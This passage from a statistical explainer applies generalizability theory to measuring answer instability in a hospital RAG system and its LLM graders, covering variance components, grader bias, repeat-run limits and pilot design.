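2. Retrieval snapshots. The system searches several times for each pair of question and wording, and the tester saves what each search returns. Snapshots are nested in these pairs, because the first snapshot for the fasting question has nothing in common with the first snapshot for the warfarin question.
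3. Generations. The language model writes several answers from each snapshot, so generations are nested in snapshots.

The model equation for a single score is:

X = μ + ν(q) + ν(w) + ν(qw) + ν(r:qw) + ν(g:r:qw)

Here μ is the overall average, q stands for the question, w for the wording, r for the retrieval and g for the generation. The colon means "nested in". Each ν is how much one condition raises or lowers the score.

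Suppose the system answers 80% of all runs correctly, but only 70% of those for the fasting question. The question effect is then −0.10. If keyword queries do 2 points worse than average over all questions, the wording effect is −0.02, and we would expect 68% of runs to be correct when the fasting question is asked in keywords. Only 50% are, so the question-by-wording effect is −0.18. One search returns an outdated leaflet near the top, and only 20% of the answers written from that snapshot are correct, so the retrieval effect is −0.30. A correct answer from that snapshot scores 1, so its generation effect is +0.80. The overall average and the five effects add up to this answer's score of 1.

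The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance:

σ²(X) = σ²(q) + σ²(w) + σ²(qw) + σ²(r:qw) + σ²(g:r:qw)

Each term on the right is a variance component. The last one also includes variance from any source the design leaves out. For example, if the grader sometimes scores identical answers differently, that variation counts as generation variance.

Treating runs as crossed with questions can make a system look more stable than it is. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6 to 1.2% of the variance of repeated runs to "pure repeat effects" and concludes that rerun noise does not drive the scores. But such an effect is a shift in the average of a whole run, and these averages are steady even when many answers flip. *ReasonBENCH* calls the remaining 25 to 27% of the variance unexplained. Most of it should be changes between runs of the same question, because the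 analysis had already removed the differences between questions and between systems on each question.

### What a simpler test cannot separate

If a tester reruns the whole system without saving snapshots, each answer comes with its own search, so the tester can't tell from the scores whether the search or the generation changed the verdict. Other shortcuts merge other variance components. The last column gives the merged variance for the worked example below.

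| Shortcut | Components that merge | Merged variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning without saved snapshots | Retrieval and generation | 0.046 |
| Running each wording once | Question-by-wording, retrieval and generation | 0.058 |
| Writing separate paraphrases for each question | Wording and question-by-wording | 0.014 |
| Using only one wording | Question and question-by-wording | 0.112 |

Using only one wording is the most misleading of these shortcuts because it mixes error with signal, while the other three mix different kinds of error. If the system fails on the fasting question only when the nurse types keywords, testing with keywords alone would make the question itself look hard.

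*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one", meaning that when a facet has only one condition, its effects can't be separated from those of something else. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) has this problem. It scored 122 configurations of a RAG system on 56 questions for faithfulness, that is, whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The query expansion method and the rule for when to search each explained about 22% of the variance. But each configuration has only one score per question (6,832 in total), so there is no way to tell whether a configuration that did badly on a question would do so again.

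The problem also arises when researchers fix a condition to simplify a study. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, always used 42 as the random seed, so its results cannot show how much another seed would have changed the scores.

A more detailed formula helps only if the fitted model includes the terms it needs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, gives a formula with separate terms for prompts, models and repeated runs. But its reported components come from a fit with a single random effect for each combination of model and prompt. With that fit, we cannot tell how much of the difference between combinations comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

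### A worked example

In this invented example, a grader scores every answer 1 or 0, and the average score is 0.80. The total variance is therefore 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160.

| Component | What it reflects | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Some questions get correct answers more often than others | 0.100 | 62.5% |
| Wording | Some wordings do better on all questions | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| Question-by-wording | A wording helps on some questions and hurts on others | 0.012 | 7.5% |
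| Retrieval | Repeating the search changes the chance of a correct answer | 0.018 | 11.3% |
| Generation | Answers from the same snapshot differ | 0.028 | 17.5% |

The study that estimates these components is called a G-study. A D-study then uses them to calculate how precise other designs would be. If the tester averages each question's score over several conditions, the error shrinks. With n(w) wordings, n(r) snapshots per wording and n(g) generations per snapshot:

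relative error = σ²(qw) ÷ n(w) + σ²(r:qw) ÷ [n(w) × n(r)] + σ²(g:r:qw) ÷ [n(w) × n(r) × n(g)]

absolute error = relative error + σ²(w) ÷ n(w)

The relative error leaves out the wording component because a wording that lowers all scores by the same amount does not change which questions do better than others. It does change the level of the scores, so it belongs in the absolute error. Each error has its own coefficient:

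generalizability coefficient = σ²(q) ÷ [σ²(q) + relative error]

dependability coefficient = σ²(q) ÷ [σ²(q) + absolute error]

The generalizability coefficient is appropriate if the operator only wants to find the worst tenth of the questions, and the dependability coefficient if every question has to reach, say, 90% correct.

For a single run, the absolute error is 0.002 + 0.012 + 0.018 + 0.028 = 0.060, and the dependability coefficient is 0.100 ÷ 0.160 = 0.625. The generalizability coefficient is slightly higher, at 0.100 ÷ 0.158 = 0.633. The two are close because the wording component is only 0.002.

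Now suppose the tester can afford five calls to the language model per question.

| Use of the five calls | Absolute error | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Five generations from one snapshot | 0.002 + 0.012 + 0.018 + 0.028/5 = 0.0376 | 0.727 |
| Five fresh retrievals with one generation each | 0.002 + 0.012 + (0.018 + 0.028)/5 = 0.0232 | 0.812 |
| Five wordings with one retrieval and one generation each | (0.002 + 0.012 + 0.018 + 0.028)/5 = 0.0120 | 0.893 |

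Five generations reduce only the generation component. Even with unlimited generations, the dependability would not rise above 0.100 ÷ 0.132 = 0.758, because all the answers would depend on the same search. Five wordings reduce every error component, since each new wording also brings a new search and a new answer. For the same number of calls, varying the highest level therefore gives the most dependable scores, whatever the sizes of the components. Generating five answers from one snapshot still shows how much generation varies, and it needs four fewer searches.

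### From variances to disagreement rates

For 0/1 scores, variance components can be converted into disagreement rates, which are easier to explain to a hospital manager. For a single question, the disagreement rate of 2p(1 − p) is twice the variance of the verdicts. Across all questions, the disagreement rate is twice the sum of the variance components for the factors that differ between the two runs.

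| What the two runs share | Calculation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Question, wording and snapshot | 2 × 0.028 | 5.6% |
| Question and wording | 2 × (0.018 + 0.028) | 9.2% |
| Question only | 2 × (0.002 + 0.012 + 0.018 + 0.028) | 12.0% |

Two full reruns of the same query disagree 9.2% of the time. If the search always returned the same passages, they would still disagree 5.6% of the time. Retrieval accounts for the other 3.6 percentage points, so freezing the search results could remove at most 39% of the disagreement.

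Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If two graders, or two runs, agree on a share p(o) of the verdicts and would agree on a share p(e) by chance, kappa is (p(o) − p(e)) ÷ (1 − p(e)). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, describes kappa as the counterpart of the generalizability coefficient for categorical verdicts. In the example, two runs with different wordings agree on 88% of the verdicts and would agree on 0.80² + 0.20² = 68% by chance. Kappa is then 0.20 ÷ 0.32 = 0.625, which equals the single-run dependability.

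### Answers that fall into categories

Sometimes the tester has no verdicts, only answers grouped by meaning into categories such as "six hours", "from midnight" and "two hours". The categories can't be averaged, but the tester can still compare disagreement rates. The tester can give each category its own 0/1 score, so that "six hours" becomes 1, 0, 0 and "from midnight" becomes 0, 1, 0. When two answers fall into different categories, exactly two of these scores differ, so the overall disagreement rate is half the sum of the rates for the separate scores. Each score has its own variance components, so the total disagreement splits in the same way.

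Suppose two answers differ in meaning 8% of the time when they come from the same snapshot, 14% when the system searches again, and 20% when the wording changes too. Generation then accounts for 8 percentage points, retrieval for 6 and wording for 6. The tester cannot calculate a coefficient from these rates because there is no meaningful variance between questions. "Six hours", for example, is not a possible answer to the question about warfarin. The subtraction is only approximate if the grader's judgments do not form consistent groups, as occasionally happened in Ning and Li's tests.

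To find the source of disagreement, Gupta and colleagues instead took each pair of answers that their grader judged different and looked for the first step at which the two runs diverged.

| First step that differed | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Retrieval | 43.9% |
| Intermediate reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of retrieval steps | 12.2% |
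| Generation only | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Nearly half of the retrieval cases came from the number of parallel searches in the first round. Of the pairs that differed only in generation, 185 made directly contradictory factual claims.

The 43.9% and the 39% in the worked example measure different things. When two searches return different passages, tracing the first difference attributes the whole disagreement to retrieval, even though the answers might have differed with the same passages. If every new search in the worked example returned at least one new passage, the tracing method would attribute all of the disagreement between reruns to retrieval, although more than half of it would occur on a single snapshot. The figures from Gupta and colleagues are a good guide to where runs start to diverge, but they do not show how much more stable the answers would be with fixed retrieval.

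### Agreement between runs and generalizability

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) applies the theory to language models that grade short texts and shows how much a simple rerun can overstate reliability. In its example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time, and three models rate how appropriate each request is on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model uses four versions of the instructions and rates every text five times with each version, which makes 7,200 ratings. All the data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how any real model behaves.

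When the same model rated the same texts again with the same prompt, the ratings agreed very well, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when prompts and models counted as sources of error, a single rating had a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67.

The components explain the gap.

| Component | Variance | Share |
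|---|---|---|
| Texts (signal) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Text-by-prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Text-by-model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt-by-model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Text-by-prompt-by-model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and other error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

A model that rates a text higher than the other models do will do so again on the next run, so this difference counts as signal when runs are compared. Three variance components involve both the text and the choice of prompt or model. Adding them to the text variance gives 1.367 ÷ (1.367 + 0.108) = 0.93, the same as the agreement between runs. Counting them as error gives 1.089 ÷ 1.475 = 0.74.

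Five runs of one configuration raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls with two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. In the RAG example, too, five generations from one snapshot were the least effective use of five calls. Kishore also built a preference for long texts into all three simulated models, and this preference counted as signal, so even the lower coefficients were somewhat too high.

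### Estimating the components

The classical method is analysis of variance. Suppose the tester in the worked example uses 200 questions, five wordings, two snapshots for each pair of question and wording, and two generations from each snapshot, which makes 4,000 answers. The software calculates a mean square for each source of variance. For retrieval, it averages the two scores from each snapshot, measures how much these averages vary between snapshots of the same question and wording, and multiplies the result by two, the number of scores in each average.

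An average of two generations still contains some generation variance, so the retrieval mean square overestimates the variance from retrieval alone. The tester corrects for this by subtracting the generation mean square, and handles the other sources similarly.

| Source | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Retrieval | 0.064 | (0.064 − 0.028) ÷ 2 = 0.018 |
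| Question-by-wording | 0.112 | (0.112 − 0.064) ÷ 4 = 0.012 |
| Wording | 1.712 | (1.712 − 0.112) ÷ 800 = 0.002 |
| Question | 2.112 | (2.112 − 0.112) ÷ 20 = 0.100 |

The divisors are the numbers of answers that share the effect. For example, each wording appears in 800 answers.

The formula in Mustahsan and colleagues uses the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions without subtracting the noise in those averages, which inflates the signal. This hardly matters with 64 runs per question. With eight runs, the number they used for one expensive model, a true intraclass correlation of 0.50 would come out as 0.53.

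A mixed model gives the same components by another route. The analyst specifies a random effect for each source, and the software finds the variances that best fit the data. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the RAG design needs one line:

`score ~ 1 + (1|question) + (1|wording) + (1|question:wording) + (1|question:wording:snapshot)`

The residual is the generation component. Each snapshot needs a label and at least two generations, or the software cannot separate retrieval variance from generation variance. In the simulated data, Kishore found that analysis of variance and the mixed model agreed to three decimal places. Mixed models are more practical when some answers are missing, for example because the system timed out. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. But real failures are rarely random. If the system times out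 mostly on hard questions, leaving out those runs will make it look better and more stable than it is.

### Negative estimates

Subtraction can produce a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. If the retrieval mean square were 0.026 and the generation mean square 0.028, the retrieval component would be −0.001. This can easily happen when a component is small or the facet has few levels. It can also be a sign that the model is wrong.

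Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in later calculations. Shavelson and Webb point out that the modified estimates are biased. If the true component is zero, about half of the estimates will be slightly positive and the rest will become zero, so the average is too high. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of how much language models' measured preferences depend on the measurement method, also sets negative estimates to zero, but it identifies each one in the results and treats it as a sign that the design could not separate the facet from noise. A tester who reports "retrieval variance: 0" without such a note may lead readers to believe that the search never affected the answers.

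Bayesian estimation rules out negative values from the start and gives a range of plausible values for each component instead of a single one. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies the theory to language models and prompts, calculates both coefficients for many draws from this range, so their intervals reflect the uncertainty in all the components. With few levels, though, the result can depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about the variances.

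### Facets with few levels

A variance estimated from a few conditions is very imprecise, no matter how many answers the tester collects for each. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from n conditions is about √(2 ÷ (n − 1)) times the variance itself. The standard error is therefore about 100% of the variance for three wordings, 71% for five and 50% for nine. In the worked example, the wording component of 0.002 has a standard error of about 0.0015, even though it was estimated from 4,000 answers.

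In Kishore's tutorial, the 95% interval for the prompt component runs from 0.016 to 0.996, and the interval for the model component runs from 0.020 to 4.136. These are variances on a scale of only six points. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings. In simulations reviewed by Shavelson and Webb, stable estimates for a facet needed at least eight levels.

The coefficient is also hard to estimate precisely when the object of measurement has few levels. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared language models on safety tests, so models were the object of measurement. The facets were four benchmarks and four scaffolds, which are the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work. Only five models had complete data, and the generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the tests rank models well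 or cannot rank them at all. The model-by-benchmark component made up 59% of the variance, so the ranking seems to depend strongly on the benchmark, but five models are too few to estimate how strongly.

RAG tests usually have plenty of questions, so the estimates for questions, retrieval and generation are more precise. But the standard formulas assume normally distributed effects and can give standard errors that are far too small for 0/1 scores. In the worked example, they give the generation component a standard error of 0.0009. With two generations per snapshot, the estimate is half the disagreement rate among 2,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a rate of 5.6% would have a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, so the component's would be half that, 0.0026, which is almost three times what the formulas give. Pairs from the same question are not independent, so the true uncertainty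 is probably larger still. A better method is to resample whole questions many times, recalculate the components each time and see how much they vary. This does not cover the uncertainty from having only five wordings.

### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the tester wants to generalize beyond the conditions in the test, and fixed if the tested conditions are the only ones of interest. Users' own phrasings are a random facet, because next week's users will type something new. If nurses choose their question from a menu and the software always sends the same text, wording is a fixed facet.

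Fixing a facet moves variance from error to signal. With one fixed wording, the question-by-wording component counts as part of what the tester wants to measure, since the system will always receive the question in that form. The single-run dependability in the worked example rises from 0.625 to (0.100 + 0.012) ÷ 0.158 = 0.709. The answers are no more stable than before, and the higher figure applies only to the fixed wording, so it doesn't cover a nurse who types the question in their own words.

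Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives a similar example with essays. The generalizability coefficient is 0.74 when the three essay topics are treated as a sample from many possible topics, and 0.88 when they are the only topics of interest. Brennan adds that treating all facets as fixed makes no sense, because every repetition would then use identical conditions and the error would be zero by definition.

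Wordings are almost never a true random sample, since nobody has a list of all the ways to ask about fasting. Shavelson and Webb discuss the objection that test developers choose their items rather than draw them at random. They suggest a looser standard, exchangeability, under which a facet can count as random if the tester would have been equally willing to use other conditions instead. Five phrasings from the hospital's search log would be exchangeable with other phrasings from the log, but probably not with questions that patients type at home.

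The standard is harder to meet when the conditions differ in kind. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three prompting methods (a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates RAG) as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. It is debatable whether three such distinct methods can represent all the others. In such cases, a tester can follow Shavelson and Webb's advice for fixed facets and report the results for each condition as well as the average.

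### Linear and logistic models

The worked example uses a linear model, in which effects add on the scale of the score. Many statisticians prefer a logistic model for 0/1 scores, because a linear one can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. A logistic model adds effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* notes that researchers have used both kinds of model for generalizability theory.

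The choice between a linear and a logistic model affects how the variance splits. Suppose a wording raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 for every question. A question with a 50% chance of a correct answer rises to 73%, but one at 95% rises only to 98%. This is a pure wording effect in a logistic model, but in a linear model it is partly a question-by-wording effect, because the wording helps some questions much more than others. Both descriptions are valid, but a tester comparing variance components from two studies has to check that both used the same scale.

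Generation variance can also disappear from a logistic analysis. The model describes the probability of a correct answer, and the random draw that turns this probability into a 1 or 0 has no variance component on the log-odds scale. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls a coefficient on that scale idealized because nobody observes the log-odds directly. In the worked example, the coefficient would omit the whole generation component, the largest source of error. Analysts often add π²/3, about 3.29, to represent the random draw, but this value is the same for every system, so it does not measure how much a particular one varies.

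Logistic models usually assume that the log-odds of success are normally distributed across questions. This assumption fits poorly when most questions always succeed or always fail, as in the data of Gupta and colleagues. The log-odds of a question that never fails are infinite, so the estimated variance between questions depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

The linear scale is usually better for reporting answer instability, because each component is half of a disagreement rate that users would experience. Estimating the components does not require normally distributed effects, although the usual intervals do. A tester who needs a logistic model, for example to predict the results for a question with only a few runs, can convert its output to the linear scale. The software simulates many questions, wordings and searches from the fitted model, calculates the probability of a correct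 answer for each, and splits the variance of the simulated scores.

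## How many questions, graders and repeat runs a test needs

If a language model grades each new answer once, inconsistency in its grading counts as instability in the answers. Suppose the hospital's system gave exactly the same answer to the fasting question every time, and the grader marked it correct on 95% of attempts. Two runs would still get different verdicts 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

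### Grading saved answers again

The tester measures the grader's share by grading each saved answer at least twice and counting how often two verdicts on the same answer differ. In the worked example, two answers from the same retrieval snapshot get different verdicts 5.6% of the time. If two gradings of one saved answer differ 2.0% of the time, changes in the answers account for the other 3.6 percentage points. The generation component of 0.028 then splits into 0.018 for the answers and 0.010 for the grader. Grading every answer five times would cut the grader's part to 0.002 and raise the single-run dependability from 0.625 to 0.658, without another call to the RAG system.

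The noise can be much larger when the grader has to make a close choice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, pick the better of two saved answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a task went against its own majority verdict, and for 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other. The test was deliberately hard because both answers in a pair were usually good, so checking a fasting time against a guideline should be easier. The two answers were also shown in random order, which may explain some of the changes in verdict.

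*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested GPT-4o Mini as a grader on measures common in RAG, such as faithfulness to the retrieved passages. The model graded 200 cases per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but typical gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were about the same size.

### Consistent graders can still disagree

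*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that agreement between repeat runs of one grader with the same instructions measures the noise in the grader's text generation. A tester has to vary the phrasing of the instructions to find out how much it affects the grades.

Graders can also differ in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays three times each. One or two gradings were enough for a dependability of at least 0.80, counting only the noise within one grader. But on the Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this gap. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated grading makes a score more precise but does not remove the grader's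 bias.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) provides similar evidence for RAG. Claude Opus 4.6 used a 1-to-5 scale to score answers about five long public documents against reference answers. Chong then had the saved answers regraded in several ways.

| Second grading | Answers | Average difference | Correlation with first grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grader, reworded instructions | 758 | +0.05 | 0.95 |
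| Claude Opus 5.5 | 758 | −0.53 | 0.84 |
| gpt-6-sol | 758 | −0.85 | 0.80 |
| First human rater | 24 | −0.43 | 0.69 |
| Second human rater | 24 | −0.96 | 0.64 |

Changing the instructions made little difference, but the other graders scored the answers 0.43 to 0.96 points lower on average. The two people's scores correlated at only 0.61, so part of the disagreement is probably because reasonable graders can score the same answer differently.

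A grader's strictness doesn't affect a comparison between two versions of a system if the same grader scores both and is equally strict with both. Chong's main finding, that checking answers for completeness after generation helped most, held in all three automated regradings. But if a system has to average 4 out of 5, the choice of grader can decide whether it passes. Chong's answers averaged 4.04 with the original grader and would average about 3.2 with gpt-6-sol.

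Agreement can also be lower than in Chong's study. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, two graders scored 80 matched cases for faithfulness, and the Kendall's tau between their rankings was only 0.38.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no robust evidence that graders broadly miss errors in their own model's answers. The study planted false claims in RAG sources and gave several graders exactly the same answers. When an answer had avoided the false claim, the grader from the same model flagged that answer 4.3 percentage points less often than the other graders did, a gap the study attributes to how it labelled the answers.

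### How graders affect the overall score

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the effects of graders and their instructions together. The study used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and one saved response to each prompt from each of four language models. Excluding three refusals left 141 items. Three graders judged whether each response was safe, using five versions of the grading prompt at three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination, for a total of 50,760 calls.

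The version of 23 April 2026 attributes 43.9% of the variance to graders disagreeing over particular items, and under 5% to prompt wording. Another version of the paper breaks down the error in the overall safety rate:

| Source | Share of error in the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter on all items | 43.8% |
| Items differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagree over particular items | 16.7% |
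| Graders react differently to the grading prompt | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording has the same effect on all graders | under 0.5% |

In both versions, most of the problem comes from the graders, but the kind of disagreement with the largest share differs. The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a grader whose average is far from the others, and reviewing individual cases when graders disagree over particular items.

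A grader's strictness strongly affects an overall rate because it shifts all scores in the same direction. Chance differences between items largely cancel out over 141 items, but the effect of strictness remains however many items are added. More data can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. Messing ran simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The 95% intervals based on a single grader and prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

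On the safety items, using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts and three graders eight times each cost 120 times as much as a single run with one prompt and one grader, and lowered the error by only another 5%. The shares in the table imply that three graders with a single prompt would cut the standard error by a little under 40% at three times the cost, while three prompts with a single grader would cut it by less than 20%.

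Messing varied the instructions to the graders but kept the responses the same, so these results do not show whether a RAG system's answers would change if a nurse worded a question differently. The decomposition also cannot show which grader is right, and averaging three graders would not correct an error they all make. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.

### What repeated runs can reduce

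Even with a perfect grader, a system's average score is uncertain for two reasons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the system may answer the same question differently next time. Data noise arises because the test uses one set of questions, and another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Repeated runs average out prediction noise but don't affect data noise.

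If σ²(b) is the variance between questions, σ²(w) the average variance between runs of one question, N the number of questions and R the number of runs per question, then:

variance of the average score = [σ²(b) + σ²(w) ÷ R] ÷ N

Going from one run to infinitely many removes the second term, so the variance can fall by at most this factor:

ceiling = 1 + σ²(w) ÷ σ²(b)

If nurses choose their questions from a menu, the wording is fixed. In the worked example, the variance is then 0.112 between questions and 0.046 between runs, which gives a ceiling of 1.41. With 200 questions and one run each, the average score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Infinitely many runs of each question would lower it to 2.4 points, while 400 questions with one run each would lower it to 2.0.

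*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the ceiling for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. An automatic judge ran the programs against test cases, so the verdicts contained little grader noise. The median ceiling was 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by only 14% (1 − 1/√1.34). For the model with the highest ceiling, 1.71, the limit was about 23%. The ceilings were low because about 80% of the problems got the same verdict in all five runs.

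The deployed documentation system that Gupta and colleagues studied has the same pattern. Differences between questions accounted for 79 to 92% of the variance in whether the system found the correct page, which corresponds to a ceiling of 1.08 to 1.27. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for the system's average hit rate by 4 to 11%.

The ceiling depends on the system's settings. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and expect more variance between runs at higher temperatures. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, where prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

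### When a question costs more than a run

New questions are not free. Someone has to write each one and check its reference answer, and in a hospital that person may be a pharmacist. If c(q) is the cost of a question and c(r) the cost of running and grading it once, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is:

runs per question = √[σ²(w) × c(q) ÷ (σ²(b) × c(r))]

Suppose a run costs 10 cents, including grading. If a verified question costs $2, or 20 times as much, the worked example gives √(0.046 × 20 ÷ 0.112), or about three runs per question. If a question costs $20, it gives about nine. The exact number of runs matters little. In the programming study, for example, five runs per problem would be optimal if a problem cost 88 times as much as a run. If a problem cost a tenth of that, five runs would make the interval only 9% wider than the best design would.

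Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to learn how the variance splits, which one run per question cannot show. Two or three runs were usually enough. With that many, estimates from half the problems missed the ceiling on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.16 with all five.

### Which questions the score covers

The ceiling applies only if the test questions are a sample from a larger set. If the hospital's menu has 200 questions and the tester runs all of them, the differences between questions do not add error. The variance is then σ²(w) ÷ (N × R), and more runs keep reducing it.

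The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its February 2026 guidance, AI 800-3, on this distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". They argue that evaluators should state which one they are estimating and disclose their statistical assumptions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

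A common shortcut is to treat every result as independent, such as all 495 results from running 99 problems five times each. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

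Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models like the one in the previous section, in a form suited to 0/1 scores. In their tests on 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It can also distinguish tasks with similar average scores. The AI models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but were less consistent from run to run on the arguments. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, running each question more times increases precision, but there is no "one-size-fits-all formula" for quantifying performance.

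### Comparing two systems

Repeat runs help much more when the tester compares two systems on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the variance between questions cancels in the difference, while the two systems' run-to-run variances add.

Suppose the hospital tests a new reranker, and the two versions' underlying success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across the menu questions. The difference between versions then has a between-question variance of 2 × 0.112 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.022 and a between-run variance of 2 × 0.046 = 0.092. Repeat runs can therefore reduce the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of at most 5.1, compared with 1.41 for a single version's score. With 200 questions, using five runs per version instead of one would lower the standard error of the difference from 2.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

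Wang found the same pattern in real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis used one run and treated their scores as unrelated. Comparing the scores question by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in such paired comparisons. The low ceilings that Zhou and colleagues measured are consistent with this because they apply to a single model's score.

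### A warning against fixed run counts

The second version of *The Dice Roll Method*, the protocol for auditing brand recommendations, withdrew the first version's fixed schedule of repeat runs because the numbers behind it came from synthetic data. A later step in the analysis notebook had replaced the real study files with the output of a data generator. The first version had reported generalizability coefficients of 0.58 for five runs, 0.74 for ten and 0.81 for 15.

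In the real data, the coefficient differed greatly between two sets of questions. For 250 distinct questions, it was 0.96 with five runs, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.80. For five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27 with five runs, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Both tests measured the number of brands in an answer, which presumably varies a lot between unrelated questions but little between versions of the same one, so the second test had few real differences to detect.

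The second version replaces the schedule with a rule based on a pilot:

runs needed = 4 × variance between runs ÷ variance between questions

The 4 comes from the target of 0.80, since 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. For a target of 0.90 it would be 9. With the fixed menu wording, the worked example needs 4 × 0.046 ÷ 0.112 = 1.6 runs, which rounds up to two.

The author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company whose commercial product uses the protocol, and all five reanalysed datasets come from the author's research group. The rule does not depend on those data because it follows from the definition of the coefficient. Yagubyan's advice on graders needs more caution. The majority of 11 gradings matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average, but that figure comes from two older models and 29 tasks with closely matched answers.

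### Running a pilot

Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repetitions, or about 450 calls. A RAG system needs a different arrangement, because the repetitions have to be divided between new searches and new answers, and three wordings are too few to estimate the wording component. A pilot for the hospital could look like this:

1. Choose questions. The tester draws 30 questions at random from the search log and has a pharmacist write the reference answers.
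2. Choose wordings. Each question gets the same six types of wording, and people check that the meaning stays the same. One faulty prompt can dominate the result. In Messing's test with multiple-choice questions, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the error. A fifth prompt had left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and including its cut-off answers as errors would have raised the share to 70%.
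3. Save snapshots and rerun. The system searches twice for every pair of question and wording, and the language model writes two answers from each snapshot. This takes 360 searches and produces 720 answers.
4. Grade the saved answers. Two graders from different companies score all 720 and then score 180 of them again. People score a sample too. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove.
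5. Estimate the components. The tester fits the mixed model with added terms for the grader, and calculates intervals by resampling whole questions.
6. Spend the budget. The tester calculates the error of several affordable designs and chooses the one that most reduces it.

The tester should also keep about 20 of the saved answers and have them regraded at regular intervals. Sunkavalli found that new versions of a grading model shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts.

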